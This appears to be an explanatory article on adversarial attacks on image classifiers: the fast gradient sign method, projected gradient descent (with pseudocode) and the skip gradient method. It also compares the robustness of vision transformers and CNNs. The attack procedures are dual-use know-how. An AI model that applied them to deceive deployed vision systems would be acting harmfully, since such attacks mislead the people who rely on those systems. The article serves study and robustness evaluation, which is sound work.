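# Fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent and skip-gradient attacks on images, and how well vision transformers withstand them

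## Image classifiers, perturbation budgets and the two kinds of network

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. With images, the alteration is usually a faint pattern added to the pixels. The best-known demonstration is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), where adding a pattern too weak to see made an image classifier label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon. The paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which, like projected gradient descent (PGD) and the skip gradient method (SGM), computes such patterns from a neural network's gradients.

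Researchers developed these attacks on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. In 2020 a different design, the vision transformer (ViT), began to match CNNs in accuracy. Early studies disagreed on whether, and under what conditions, attacks developed on CNNs work less well on transformers. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) found transformers more robust than CNNs. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) found them just as vulnerable to an attacker with full access to the model. The two papers used perturbations of very different sizes and chose their test images differently, so the answer depends a good deal on how robustness is defined.

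### Pixels, scores and gradients

A network receives a color image as an array of numbers. Most of the models in these studies take images of 224 by 224 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. An ordinary image file stores each number in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels from 0 to 255. One step on that scale is called a gray level, even in a color channel. Most software divides the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

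A classifier turns this array into one score per class. A softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, which are treated as probabilities, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the dataset used in most of the comparisons, has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues write the loss as J(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, x is the image and y is the true label.

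Training and attacking differentiate the same loss function with respect to different variables. Training keeps the images fixed and uses backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer from the output back towards the input) to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and carries the chain rule one step further, to the pixels. The result, ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y), holds 150,528 derivatives, one for each number in the image. If a derivative is positive, increasing that number slightly would raise the loss, and if it is negative, decreasing the number slightly would. Computing all of them takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

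### The budget and its units

Studies cap how much an attacker may change an image, since an attacker with no limit could replace it with a different picture. The usual cap is the L-infinity budget ε, the most that any single number in the array may change. An attack looks for the image x′ that makes J(θ, x′, y) as large as possible while the largest entry of |x′ − x| stays at or below ε. The cap applies to each number separately, so all 150,528 of them may change by ε at once. Some studies instead cap the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes, which limits the total change.

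Goodfellow and colleagues justified a small ε by the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. Later work mostly uses conventional budgets. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) use 8/255 for CIFAR (small images of 32 by 32 pixels) and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust models, reasoning that no change of that size should alter the true label. They also call robustness to such perturbations necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker can also rotate or recolor an image.

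Papers write the perturbation budget in different ways. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, describe a budget of one gray level. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, label a column "0.3" for 0.3/255 and elsewhere write "16" for 16/255. Shao and colleagues write 0.001 and Mahmood and colleagues write 0.062, both on the 0-to-1 scale.

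| Fraction of 255 | On the 0-to-1 scale | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/255 | 0.0004 | smallest budget of Benz and colleagues |
| about 0.26/255 | 0.001 | smallest budget of Shao and colleagues |
| 1/255 | 0.0039 | Bhojanapalli and colleagues |
| 2.55/255 | 0.01 | largest budget in the main white-box comparison of Shao and colleagues |
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | Croce and colleagues, ImageNet |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | Croce and colleagues and Mahmood and colleagues, CIFAR |
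| 16/255 | 0.063 (or 0.062) | Mahmood and colleagues, ImageNet; transfer attacks of Benz and colleagues |

On ImageNet, Mahmood and colleagues allowed about sixty times the smallest budget in Shao and colleagues' main white-box comparison and six times the largest, so the two groups' opposite verdicts on white-box attacks concern attacks of very different strength. In a side experiment, Shao and colleagues went up to 0.1, or 25.5/255, and there PGD fooled every model they tried on practically every image. At the other end of the range, saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file erases any change of less than half a gray level. Attacks at 0.1/255 or 0.001 work only because the experimenter feeds the altered array straight into the network, so they are a fair test of how sensitive a model is but hardly a practical threat.

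The ε values in older papers need extra care because the pixel scale can differ. The panda picture's ε of .007 is one gray level, though it would be almost two on a 0-to-1 scale. GoogLeNet, the network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked, used its own pixel scale. Their ε of .25 for handwritten digits is a quarter of the whole range, or about 64/255. Such a large change is tolerable because the digits are essentially black and white.

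### What the attacker knows, and how studies keep score

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the target model's architecture and trained weights and can therefore compute its gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot compute that gradient, so they compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and submit the resulting image to the target, hoping that it errs too. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures often misclassify the same adversarial example. Other black-box attacks, unlike transfer attacks, require the attacker to send the target many queries and learn from its outputs. The US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), lists transferability under a separate heading from white-box and black-box evasion.

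Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack raises the loss of the true class and succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack lowers the loss of a wrong class chosen in advance, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains. Targeted attacks are harder to transfer to another model. One team in a contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) concluded that its targeted attack did not transfer well, while its untargeted attack, at 16/255, fooled many publicly available networks at least about 90% of the time. Shao, Mahmood, Benz and their colleagues all ran untargeted attacks.

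Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a large network, and Croce and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Studies instead report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under the attacks they tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and it can be far too high if the attacks are weak. Mahmood and colleagues tested a large pre-trained ResNet (a kind of CNN) on CIFAR-10 and measured 85.2% under FGSM but 0.0% under PGD with the same budget. To reduce the dependence on one attack and its settings, many studies now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are PGD variants that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one works without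 gradients. Each attack is run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

The attack success rate instead gives the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies. Studies differ on whether to include images that the model already got wrong before the attack. Mahmood and colleagues exclude them, as does *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), so that existing errors do not count as successful attacks. Benz and colleagues include them, as does the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), which compares every attacked image with its true label.

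Whether a success rate counts all images or only those the model first classified correctly can change which network looks more robust. On a standard set of 1,000 images, the ResNet-50 that Benz and colleagues tested was right 93.0% of the time before any attack, and a large ViT trained only on ImageNet was right 79.2% of the time. Under PGD at 0.1/255, the reported success rates were 35.8% for the ResNet and 44.9% for the ViT. But 70 of the ResNet's 358 errors and 208 of the ViT's 449 were there before the attack, assuming the attack corrected none of them. Among images that each model first got right, the attack fooled the ResNet on 288 of 930 (31.0%) and the ViT on 241 of 792 (30.4%). Benz and colleagues took figures like these as a sign that transformers can be less robust when the budget is tiny, but for this pair at least, the nine-point gap comes from counting errors that were there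 before the attack.

### A convolutional network, forwards and backwards

A CNN slides small filters over the image. Each filter is a grid of weights, often 3 by 3, and the network applies the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to an edge responds to it anywhere. The output is a stack of maps, which the next layer filters again. ResNet-50, the most common CNN in these comparisons, first shrinks a 224 by 224 image to maps of 56 by 56, then passes them through 16 blocks that shrink them to 7 by 7. It averages each final map to one number and computes the 1,000 scores from those averages.

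The blocks are the important part. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had found that plain CNNs got worse when they added layers: a 34-layer network had a higher error than an 18-layer one, even on its training data. Their remedy was the skip connection, which carries a block's input x unchanged to its output and adds it there to the result of the residual module F, a short stack of convolutions. The block computes

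x + F(x)

and F has to learn only the correction. With skip connections the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one.

Going backwards, the derivative of x + F(x) is 1 + F′(x). The gradient that arrives at a block's output thus reaches its input in two parts, one that comes down the skip connection untouched and one that the weights of F have transformed. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, extended this to a whole stack. If x_l is the input of an early block and x_L that of a much later one, then

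∂J/∂x_l = ∂J/∂x_L · (1 + ∂/∂x_l [F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1})]).

The "1" lets the gradient pass directly from the late layers to the early ones. This is only approximately true in the original ResNet, because each block ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and blocks the gradient at those positions. A few blocks also change the size of the feature maps and need a small convolution on the skip path.

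### A vision transformer, forwards and backwards

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer (ViT) with no convolutional blocks. The network cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. One learned matrix, the same for all patches, maps each patch to a vector, its patch embedding. The network adds a learned position embedding to each vector to indicate where the patch came from, and puts one extra learned vector, the class token, in front. The 197 vectors then pass through a series of blocks with the same structure, 12 in the Base model and 24 in the Large one. In a name such as ViT-B/16, B stands for Base and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

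Each block has two residual modules, each with its own skip connection. The first is self-attention, where the vectors exchange information. Every vector yields a query, a key and a value through three learned matrices. The network compares each query with all the keys by dot products, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

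where d is the length of a query. ViT-B does this 12 times in parallel in every block, with different matrices. The second module is a small feed-forward network that treats each vector on its own. After the last block the classifier reads the class token and ignores the 196 patch vectors.

The gradient therefore starts at the class token alone. In the last block it can reach the patches only through self-attention, and from there it spreads over all of them, block by block, along the skip connections and through the modules. No ReLU sits on the skip path, so the gradient splits exactly into a direct and a transformed part. A gradient that took only skip connections would stay on the class token and end at its learned starting value, which is not part of the image, so to reach a pixel it has to pass through at least one attention module. At the bottom it goes back through the embedding matrix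 patch by patch, which leaves a grid in the perturbation. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw perturbations for ViTs line up with the patch borders, whereas those for ResNets had no such grid.

### Relatives, and a confounder

*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2020) introduces DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but is trained on ImageNet alone, in some versions with a CNN as teacher. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels, merges neighbouring patches in deeper layers, and restricts attention to local windows that shift from one layer to the next. Hybrid models run a CNN first and give its feature maps to a transformer instead of raw patches. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConvNeXt, a CNN redesigned step by step to resemble Swin.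 It splits the input into patches and uses 7 by 7 filters, but has no attention.

The ConvNeXt work also showed that the training recipe alone can change accuracy, which complicates any comparison between the families. Training an ordinary ResNet-50 with the recipe usual for transformers raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, with no change to the architecture. Released transformers and CNNs differ in their training recipes and often in their training data. The main ViTs that Benz and colleagues attacked were first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of some 14 million images, while their standard ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet. They conceded that with publicly available models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors".

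## How the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent change an image

FGSM and PGD need only the gradient of a model's loss with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can run the same code on a CNN and a transformer. FGSM computes that gradient once and takes a single step, while PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient for each.

### The best step when the loss is linear

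Call the perturbation δ, an array of the same shape as the image, and write g for the gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y). If δ is small, the first-order expansion of the loss gives

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ,

where n is 150,528 for a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δᵢ is larger than ε in either direction. The L-infinity limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker can maximize each term on its own. The term gᵢδᵢ is at most ε|gᵢ|, and it gets there when δᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. Doing this for every number gives

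δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where sign turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. This is the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. According to the linear approximation, it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), and no other perturbation within the budget does better.

The formula ignores the sizes of the derivatives, so a pixel value with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative. The limit applies only to the largest change, so once one value has moved by ε, the others can move as far without exceeding it. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the changes. The best linear step is then proportional to the gradient, and most of the change goes to the pixels that affect the loss most.

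FGSM is exact for logistic regression, whereas the linear expansion is only an approximation for a deep network. Logistic regression computes one score, w·x + b, and chooses between two classes by its sign. The loss depends on the image only through this score and always rises as the score moves towards the wrong class, so the perturbation that moves the score furthest in that direction raises the loss the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original digits to 99% when FGSM changed each pixel by about 64/255.

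### How small changes add up

The same linear model explains why changes too small to see can have a large effect. If a score is w·x, a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, FGSM changes the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε.

Take 150,528 inputs, weights that are all either +0.001 or −0.001, and a budget of one gray level, so ε = 1/255. Changing one number by a gray level moves the score by 0.001/255, or about 0.000004. FGSM chooses the signs so that all the changes push the same way, and together they move the score by

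150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.59.

If the signs are random instead, most of the changes cancel. The average shift is zero, and one standard deviation is

√150,528 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.0015.

Both perturbations change every number by one gray level, but the one that follows the gradient's signs shifts the score √150,528, or about 388, times as much as a typical random one. With random signs, a one-standard-deviation shift in the score would reach 0.59 only if each number changed by about 388 gray levels, which is more than the 256 levels an image file has.

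Random noise hardly ever points in the harmful direction, so a classifier can cope with visible noise and still fail on an invisible pattern. For the same reason, training on random noise teaches a network little about resisting an attack. In a control experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits to which they had added ε or −ε at random in each pixel. It still got 86.2% of FGSM examples wrong, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

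The shift grows with the number of inputs only if the weights do not shrink at the same time. With weights of 0.001, a CIFAR image of 3,072 numbers gives a shift of 0.012. A model trained on larger images might spread the same evidence over more pixels and give each a smaller weight, in which case εmn need not grow. The argument therefore shows that a linear model with many inputs can be fragile, but not that higher resolution always makes a model more fragile.

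Goodfellow and colleagues extended the argument to deep networks. Designers choose components such as the ReLU partly because their almost linear behavior makes a network easier to train, and the researchers hypothesized that this leaves networks too linear to resist a linear attack. Before 2014, the usual guess was that deep networks fail because they are extremely nonlinear. The researchers cited the success of FGSM as evidence for their hypothesis. The network that got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong was on average 97.6% confident in its answers to them. When the researchers gradually increased ε on one digit, the class scores followed nearly straight lines with a few bends.

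*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and the study computed exactly where the pieces begin and end on the line from an image to its FGSM version. The line crossed many pieces, typically more than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. The result does rule out a network that is strictly linear around each image, but the number of pieces does not measure how much the slope changes between them. A gentle curve made of short segments also has many pieces. FGSM only requires that most of the gradient's signs, weighted by how much they matter, stay correct over a distance of ε.

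### When one step is too long

Sometimes they don't stay right. Suppose that moving a distance δ along one direction changes the loss by

δ − 1.25δ²,

and that ε = 1. At δ = 0 the slope is 1, so FGSM moves in the positive direction, and it always goes the full distance. At δ = 1 the change is 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. The attack has lowered the loss and made the model's answer better.

If the attack takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the slope, 1 − 2.5δ, after each, it continues through slopes of 0.75 at 0.1, 0.5 at 0.2 and 0.25 at 0.3. It stops at 0.4, where the slope is zero. By then it has raised the loss by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, the largest increase possible for any δ between −1 and 1. FGSM would reach the same point with an ε of 0.4 but would gain nothing with an ε of 0.8. FGSM can therefore do worse with a larger ε. An ideal attacker never would, because it could still choose the smaller change.

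*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar weakness in FGSM on a real network, the CNN Inception v3, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM halved the accuracy at 2/255, the smallest budget tested, but raising the budget sixteenfold, to 32/255, made little further difference. Accuracy came close to zero only at 128/255, where the perturbation also made the images unrecognizable to people.

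Kurakin and colleagues' remedy was the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts from the original image, x⁰ = x, and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Clip(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where Clip moves any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value. They used a step size α of one gray level and chose the number of steps as the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε in gray levels. That makes 10 steps for a budget of 8/255 and 20 for 16/255, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare. BIM fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM did at budgets below 48/255.

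They also ran a targeted version, which computes the gradient for a chosen wrong class and subtracts its sign instead of adding it. They chose the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the image. An untargeted attack on ImageNet often produces uninteresting errors, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another, whereas the least likely class is usually very different from the true one, such as an airplane when the image shows a dog.

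### Projected gradient descent, step by step

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attack has the same update as BIM but starts from a random point within the budget, and can start again from others. For an image with values from 0 to 1, the procedure is:

```
input: image x, true label y, weights θ, budget ε,
       step size α, number of steps T, number of starts R

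repeat R times:
    u ← random array, each entry uniform between −ε and ε
    z ← clip(x + u, 0, 1)
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of J(θ, z, y) with respect to z
        z ← z + α · sign(g)
        z ← clip(z, x − ε, x + ε)
        z ← clip(z, 0, 1)
    if the model misclassifies z: return z
return "no adversarial example found"
```

Setting u to zero and R to 1 gives BIM, and taking a single step of size ε with those settings gives FGSM. Papers use the names loosely, and some call the attack PGD even when it starts at the original image. "PGD-20" usually means 20 steps. Mądry and colleagues print the update formula with the gradient at the original x in every step. This is evidently a mistake, because the attack would then push in the same direction each time.

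The name "projected gradient descent" is also slightly inaccurate, because the attack increases the loss, though this is the same as descending its negative. Cevher (2024), in the lecture slides *Mathematics of Data*, calls the name incorrect and adds that practitioners take repeated FGSM steps, whereas the textbook method uses the gradient itself. Mądry and colleagues preferred the sign because it makes the step size easier to choose. An input gradient can be thousands of times larger on one image than on another, but a sign step always moves each pixel value by α, unless the derivative for that value is exactly zero.

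The first clip inside the loop is the projection, which finds the nearest point in the ε-box, the set of all arrays within ε of the original in every number. Suppose a number is originally at gray level 100, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the random start puts the number at 105. If its derivative stays positive, it goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. If the derivative then turns negative, it goes down to 106. The second clip keeps the image valid. With the same budget, a number originally at 250 can go down to 242 but only up to 255. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes, the two limits together form one smaller box, and clipping projects onto it.

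The permitted interval for each number is 2ε wide, so a number that starts at one edge can reach the other only if the number of steps T times the step size α is at least 2ε. On handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01, which add up to 0.4, less than the interval's width of 0.6. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small CNNs with 20 steps of ε/4, enough to cross the interval two and a half times.

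*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains why the random start helps. The loss can curve sharply near a data point, so the gradient there may point away from the direction that raises the loss over a longer distance. A small random step before FGSM moves the attack out of that neighborhood, and in the paper it strengthened the attack on every model. A random start also makes more perturbations possible. Without one, FGSM changes every number by the full ε, except where a derivative is zero, and so ends at a corner of the ε-box before any clipping to valid pixel values. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) points out that with a random start, the attack can also end inside the box.

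Each restart repeats the whole run from a new random point. The attacker needs only one run to succeed, so an image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies the result of every run correctly.

### What the steps cost

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The rest of the procedure takes little compute by comparison, so the total compute per image is close to that of T × R gradient computations.

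| Attack | Steps × starts | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| BIM at 16/255, Kurakin and colleagues | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| PGD, Durgule | 20 × 3 | 60 |
| Strongest PGD on digits, Mądry and colleagues | 100 × 20 | 2,000 |

Following good practice can take much more computation than the short runs in many papers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers who test defenses, reports that attacks at 8/255 generally converge in under 100 steps on CIFAR-10 and under 1,000 on ImageNet. It recommends plotting the success rate against the number of steps to see whether it levels off, and checking that doubling the steps does not fool more images. Running 1,000 steps on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes 50 million forward and backward passes, about as many as going through the training set 39 times.

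Most of the computation in projected gradient descent goes into images that the attack never gets the model to misclassify. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 at 4/255 with steps of one gray level, and the median image needed three steps to be misclassified. An attacker who checks the prediction after each step can stop as soon as it is wrong. Doldo and colleagues found that three widely used attack libraries always ran every step without checking.

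They also found a way to give up early. With a fixed step size, PGD often ends up jumping back and forth between the same few points, usually because the loss keeps rising beyond the edge of the box and the projection keeps pulling the image back. Nothing in the loop is random after the start, so once an image returns to an earlier point it will repeat the same steps forever. Stopping at the first repeat cut the number of steps on an adversarially trained ConvNeXt from 29.1 million to 2.7 million and left its measured robust accuracy at exactly 58.15%. (Adversarial training means training on attacked images.)

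In the one-dimensional example above, steps of 0.15 instead of 0.1 cause such a cycle. The attack moves to 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, where the slope is negative, so it returns to 0.3 and keeps alternating between the last two points without settling on the peak at 0.4. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) traces the problem to the constant step size. Ordinary gradient steps get shorter as the slope flattens, but sign steps don't, and the classical proofs of convergence require steps that shrink. The paper proposes shrinking them on a schedule. In practice, a fixed step weakens the attack less than the theory might suggest. On four of the five ImageNet models that Doldo and colleagues tested, the robust accuracy measured with plain PGD was within one percentage point of the RobustBench figure, which is based on a larger set of attacks.

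### Why researchers treat PGD as a strong attack

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD arguably the most widely used first-order attack, meaning one that uses the loss and its gradient but no second derivatives. PGD's standing rests largely on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. Maximizing a deep network's loss over the ε-box looks hopeless in theory, because the loss can have a huge number of local peaks and a gradient method climbs whichever one is nearest. The experiment tested how much it matters which peak the method reaches.

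For five images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box and recorded the final loss of every run. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, and the loss dipped along the line between two of them, so they were separate peaks. But for any one image and network, the peaks had nearly the same height, with no outliers. One run was therefore about as good as another, and even a very large number of restarts did not find a much higher loss.

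From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does. As further evidence, they trained networks on PGD examples and found that they also resisted other attacks. They reported that their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 56.1% of test images under FGSM at 8/255, 45.8% under 20-step PGD and 46.8% under a 30-step attack with a different loss function.

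The paper acknowledges that isolated peaks with a much higher loss may exist. Random starts find such a peak only if one of them lands in the region from which the gradient leads there. If that region takes up a millionth of the box, 100,000 random starts have about a 90% chance of all missing it. Regions that small are easy to imagine in 150,528 dimensions, because requiring just 20 of the numbers to start on the correct side of their original values reduces the share to about one in a million.

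Small differences in loss can also matter for robust accuracy, which depends on whether the loss gets high enough to change the model's answer. For an image close to that threshold, a slightly higher peak is enough. On the *mnist challenge* page, where Mądry and colleagues invited others to attack their digit network, 100-step PGD lowered the network's accuracy to 92.52% with one start and 89.62% with 50. By May 2018, another contestant's attack had lowered it to 88.85%. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a similar case on CIFAR-10. Increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered an adversarially trained model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but running 100 steps from each of 1,000 starts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from a sample of 1,000 images, though the drop is probably too large to be due to chance.

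For small networks, researchers can measure exactly how often PGD misses an adversarial example. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) translated each attack into an optimization problem. For every image, a solver either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. On a small CNN for handwritten digits, trained to resist changes of up to 0.1, PGD produced errors on 4.11% of the test images, while adversarial examples existed for 4.38%. On a version trained and tested at 0.4, PGD produced errors on 39.22%, while adversarial examples existed for 48.98%. PGD therefore missed 976 of the 10,000 digits in the second test, many of which required nearly the whole budget to cause an error.

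Both networks were trained with a method based on provable bounds, so the gap may be a different size on ordinary networks. ImageNet models are far too large for such a solver. But on any network, accuracy under PGD can be higher than robust accuracy, never lower.

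## How the skip gradient method makes attacks carry over to other models

PGD perturbs an image to increase the loss of one particular network. In a transfer attack, that network is only a surrogate for the target, and perturbations that fool it on every image may not change the target's predictions. The skip gradient method (SGM) changes how the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient so that the perturbations are more likely to fool other networks too.

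### Why many-step attacks often fail on other models

In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3 with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and tested the resulting images on other CNNs. All the models had classified the 1,000 original images correctly. Ten steps of BIM fooled Inception v3 on every image, while FGSM fooled it on 72.3%. FGSM fooled a 152-layer ResNet more often than BIM did, on 25.3% of images compared with 16.2%. BIM's success on the other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten.

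The researchers call this overfitting and compare computing an adversarial example to training a model, with the surrogate as the training data. Networks that learn the same task have similar decision boundaries, but each also has small irregular regions near an image where it errs and the others don't. An attack that closely follows one network's gradient can easily end up in such a region.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, link overfitting to interactions between pixels. Two pixel changes interact if one alters how much the other contributes to the attack. They prove that, in a simplified attack that steps along the gradient rather than its sign, many steps produce larger average interactions than one long step. In their tests on ResNets and DenseNets (another family of CNNs), perturbations with larger interactions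 transferred worse. A possible reason is that a pattern that works only as a whole fails on a network that responds to just part of it.

Extra steps don't always hurt transfer. Dong and colleagues found that BIM examples computed on Inception v4 fooled Inception v3 slightly more often than FGSM examples did (35.8% against 32.7%). But the extra steps helped far less on Inception v3 than on Inception v4 itself, where they raised the success rate from 61.0% to 99.9%.

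Two early remedies make the attack less dependent on any single gradient. Dong and colleagues added momentum, so the attack keeps a running sum of past gradients, each scaled to the same total size, and steps along the sign of that sum. This steadies the direction and can carry the attack past a small irregular region. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) instead transforms the image at random before computing the gradient. At each step, with probability one half, the attack enlarges the image from 299 pixels wide to a random width below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330. The perturbation then has to work at several sizes and positions. At 15/255, BIM computed on Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 on 14.8% of images. Random transformations raised this to 35.5%, momentum to 36.6%, and the two together to 63.9%.

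### Giving less weight to long paths

Neither remedy makes any use of the surrogate's architecture. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, introduced SGM, which does. Take three consecutive residual blocks, each of which turns its input z into z + f(z). If z₀ is the input of the first block and z₃ the output of the last, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′).

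Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′ + f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′ + f₃′f₂′f₁′.

Each term corresponds to one path the gradient can take backwards through the blocks. The 1 is the path that uses only skip connections, and f₂′ is the path that goes through the second residual module and skips the other two. The number of paths doubles with every block, so the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 give 2¹⁶ = 65,536 paths.

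SGM multiplies the derivative of every residual module by a decay factor γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1:

∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′).

A path through k residual modules has the weight γᵏ, so setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary gradient. With γ = 0.5, a path through one module keeps half its weight, a path through three keeps an eighth, and the single path through all 16 modules of ResNet-50 keeps 1/65,536.

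As a scalar example, let z₀ be one pixel value, let ∂J/∂z₃ be 1, and let the three derivatives be −1.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary gradient is (−0.5)(1.4)(1.2) = −0.84. With γ = 0.5 it becomes (0.25)(1.2)(1.1) = 0.33. The results differ because γ reduces the contributions of longer paths more.

| Residual modules on the path | Sum of these paths | Weight with γ = 0.5 | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
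| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.9 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.82 | 0.25 | −0.205 |
| 3 | −0.12 | 0.125 | −0.015 |
| All paths | −0.84 | | 0.33 |

The sign has flipped, so PGD would lower this pixel value by one step, while PGD with SGM would raise it by one step. Only the relative weights of the paths matter here, because FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, which halving the whole gradient would not change.

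SGM's value of 0.33 has the wrong sign for the surrogate. The true derivative is −0.84, so a small increase in the pixel value lowers the surrogate's loss. SGM allows such errors on the surrogate because the resulting direction may work on more networks. Wu and colleagues argue that the skip connections preserve low-level features, which different networks are more likely to share.

SGM changes only the line of the PGD procedure that computes the gradient g, and leaves the forward pass, loss, step size and projection as they were. The same change works in FGSM or an attack with momentum. It needs no additional gradient computations, since the attacker only multiplies by γ during the backward pass. In Wu and colleagues' results, "SGM" means FGSM with SGM for one-step attacks and PGD with SGM for longer ones.

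### What the original experiments found

The skip gradient method (SGM) came from an experiment on ResNet-18. Wu and colleagues ran BIM at 16/255 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images, sending the gradient through either the skip connection or the residual module at each of the last three blocks. They then tested the resulting images on VGG19, an older CNN without skip connections. Skipping the last two residual modules raised the attack's success rate on VGG19 from 52.52% to 62.10%. Skipping more modules does not always help, because the gradient eventually carries too little information about the image. SGM therefore shrinks the contribution of the residual modules instead of removing it.

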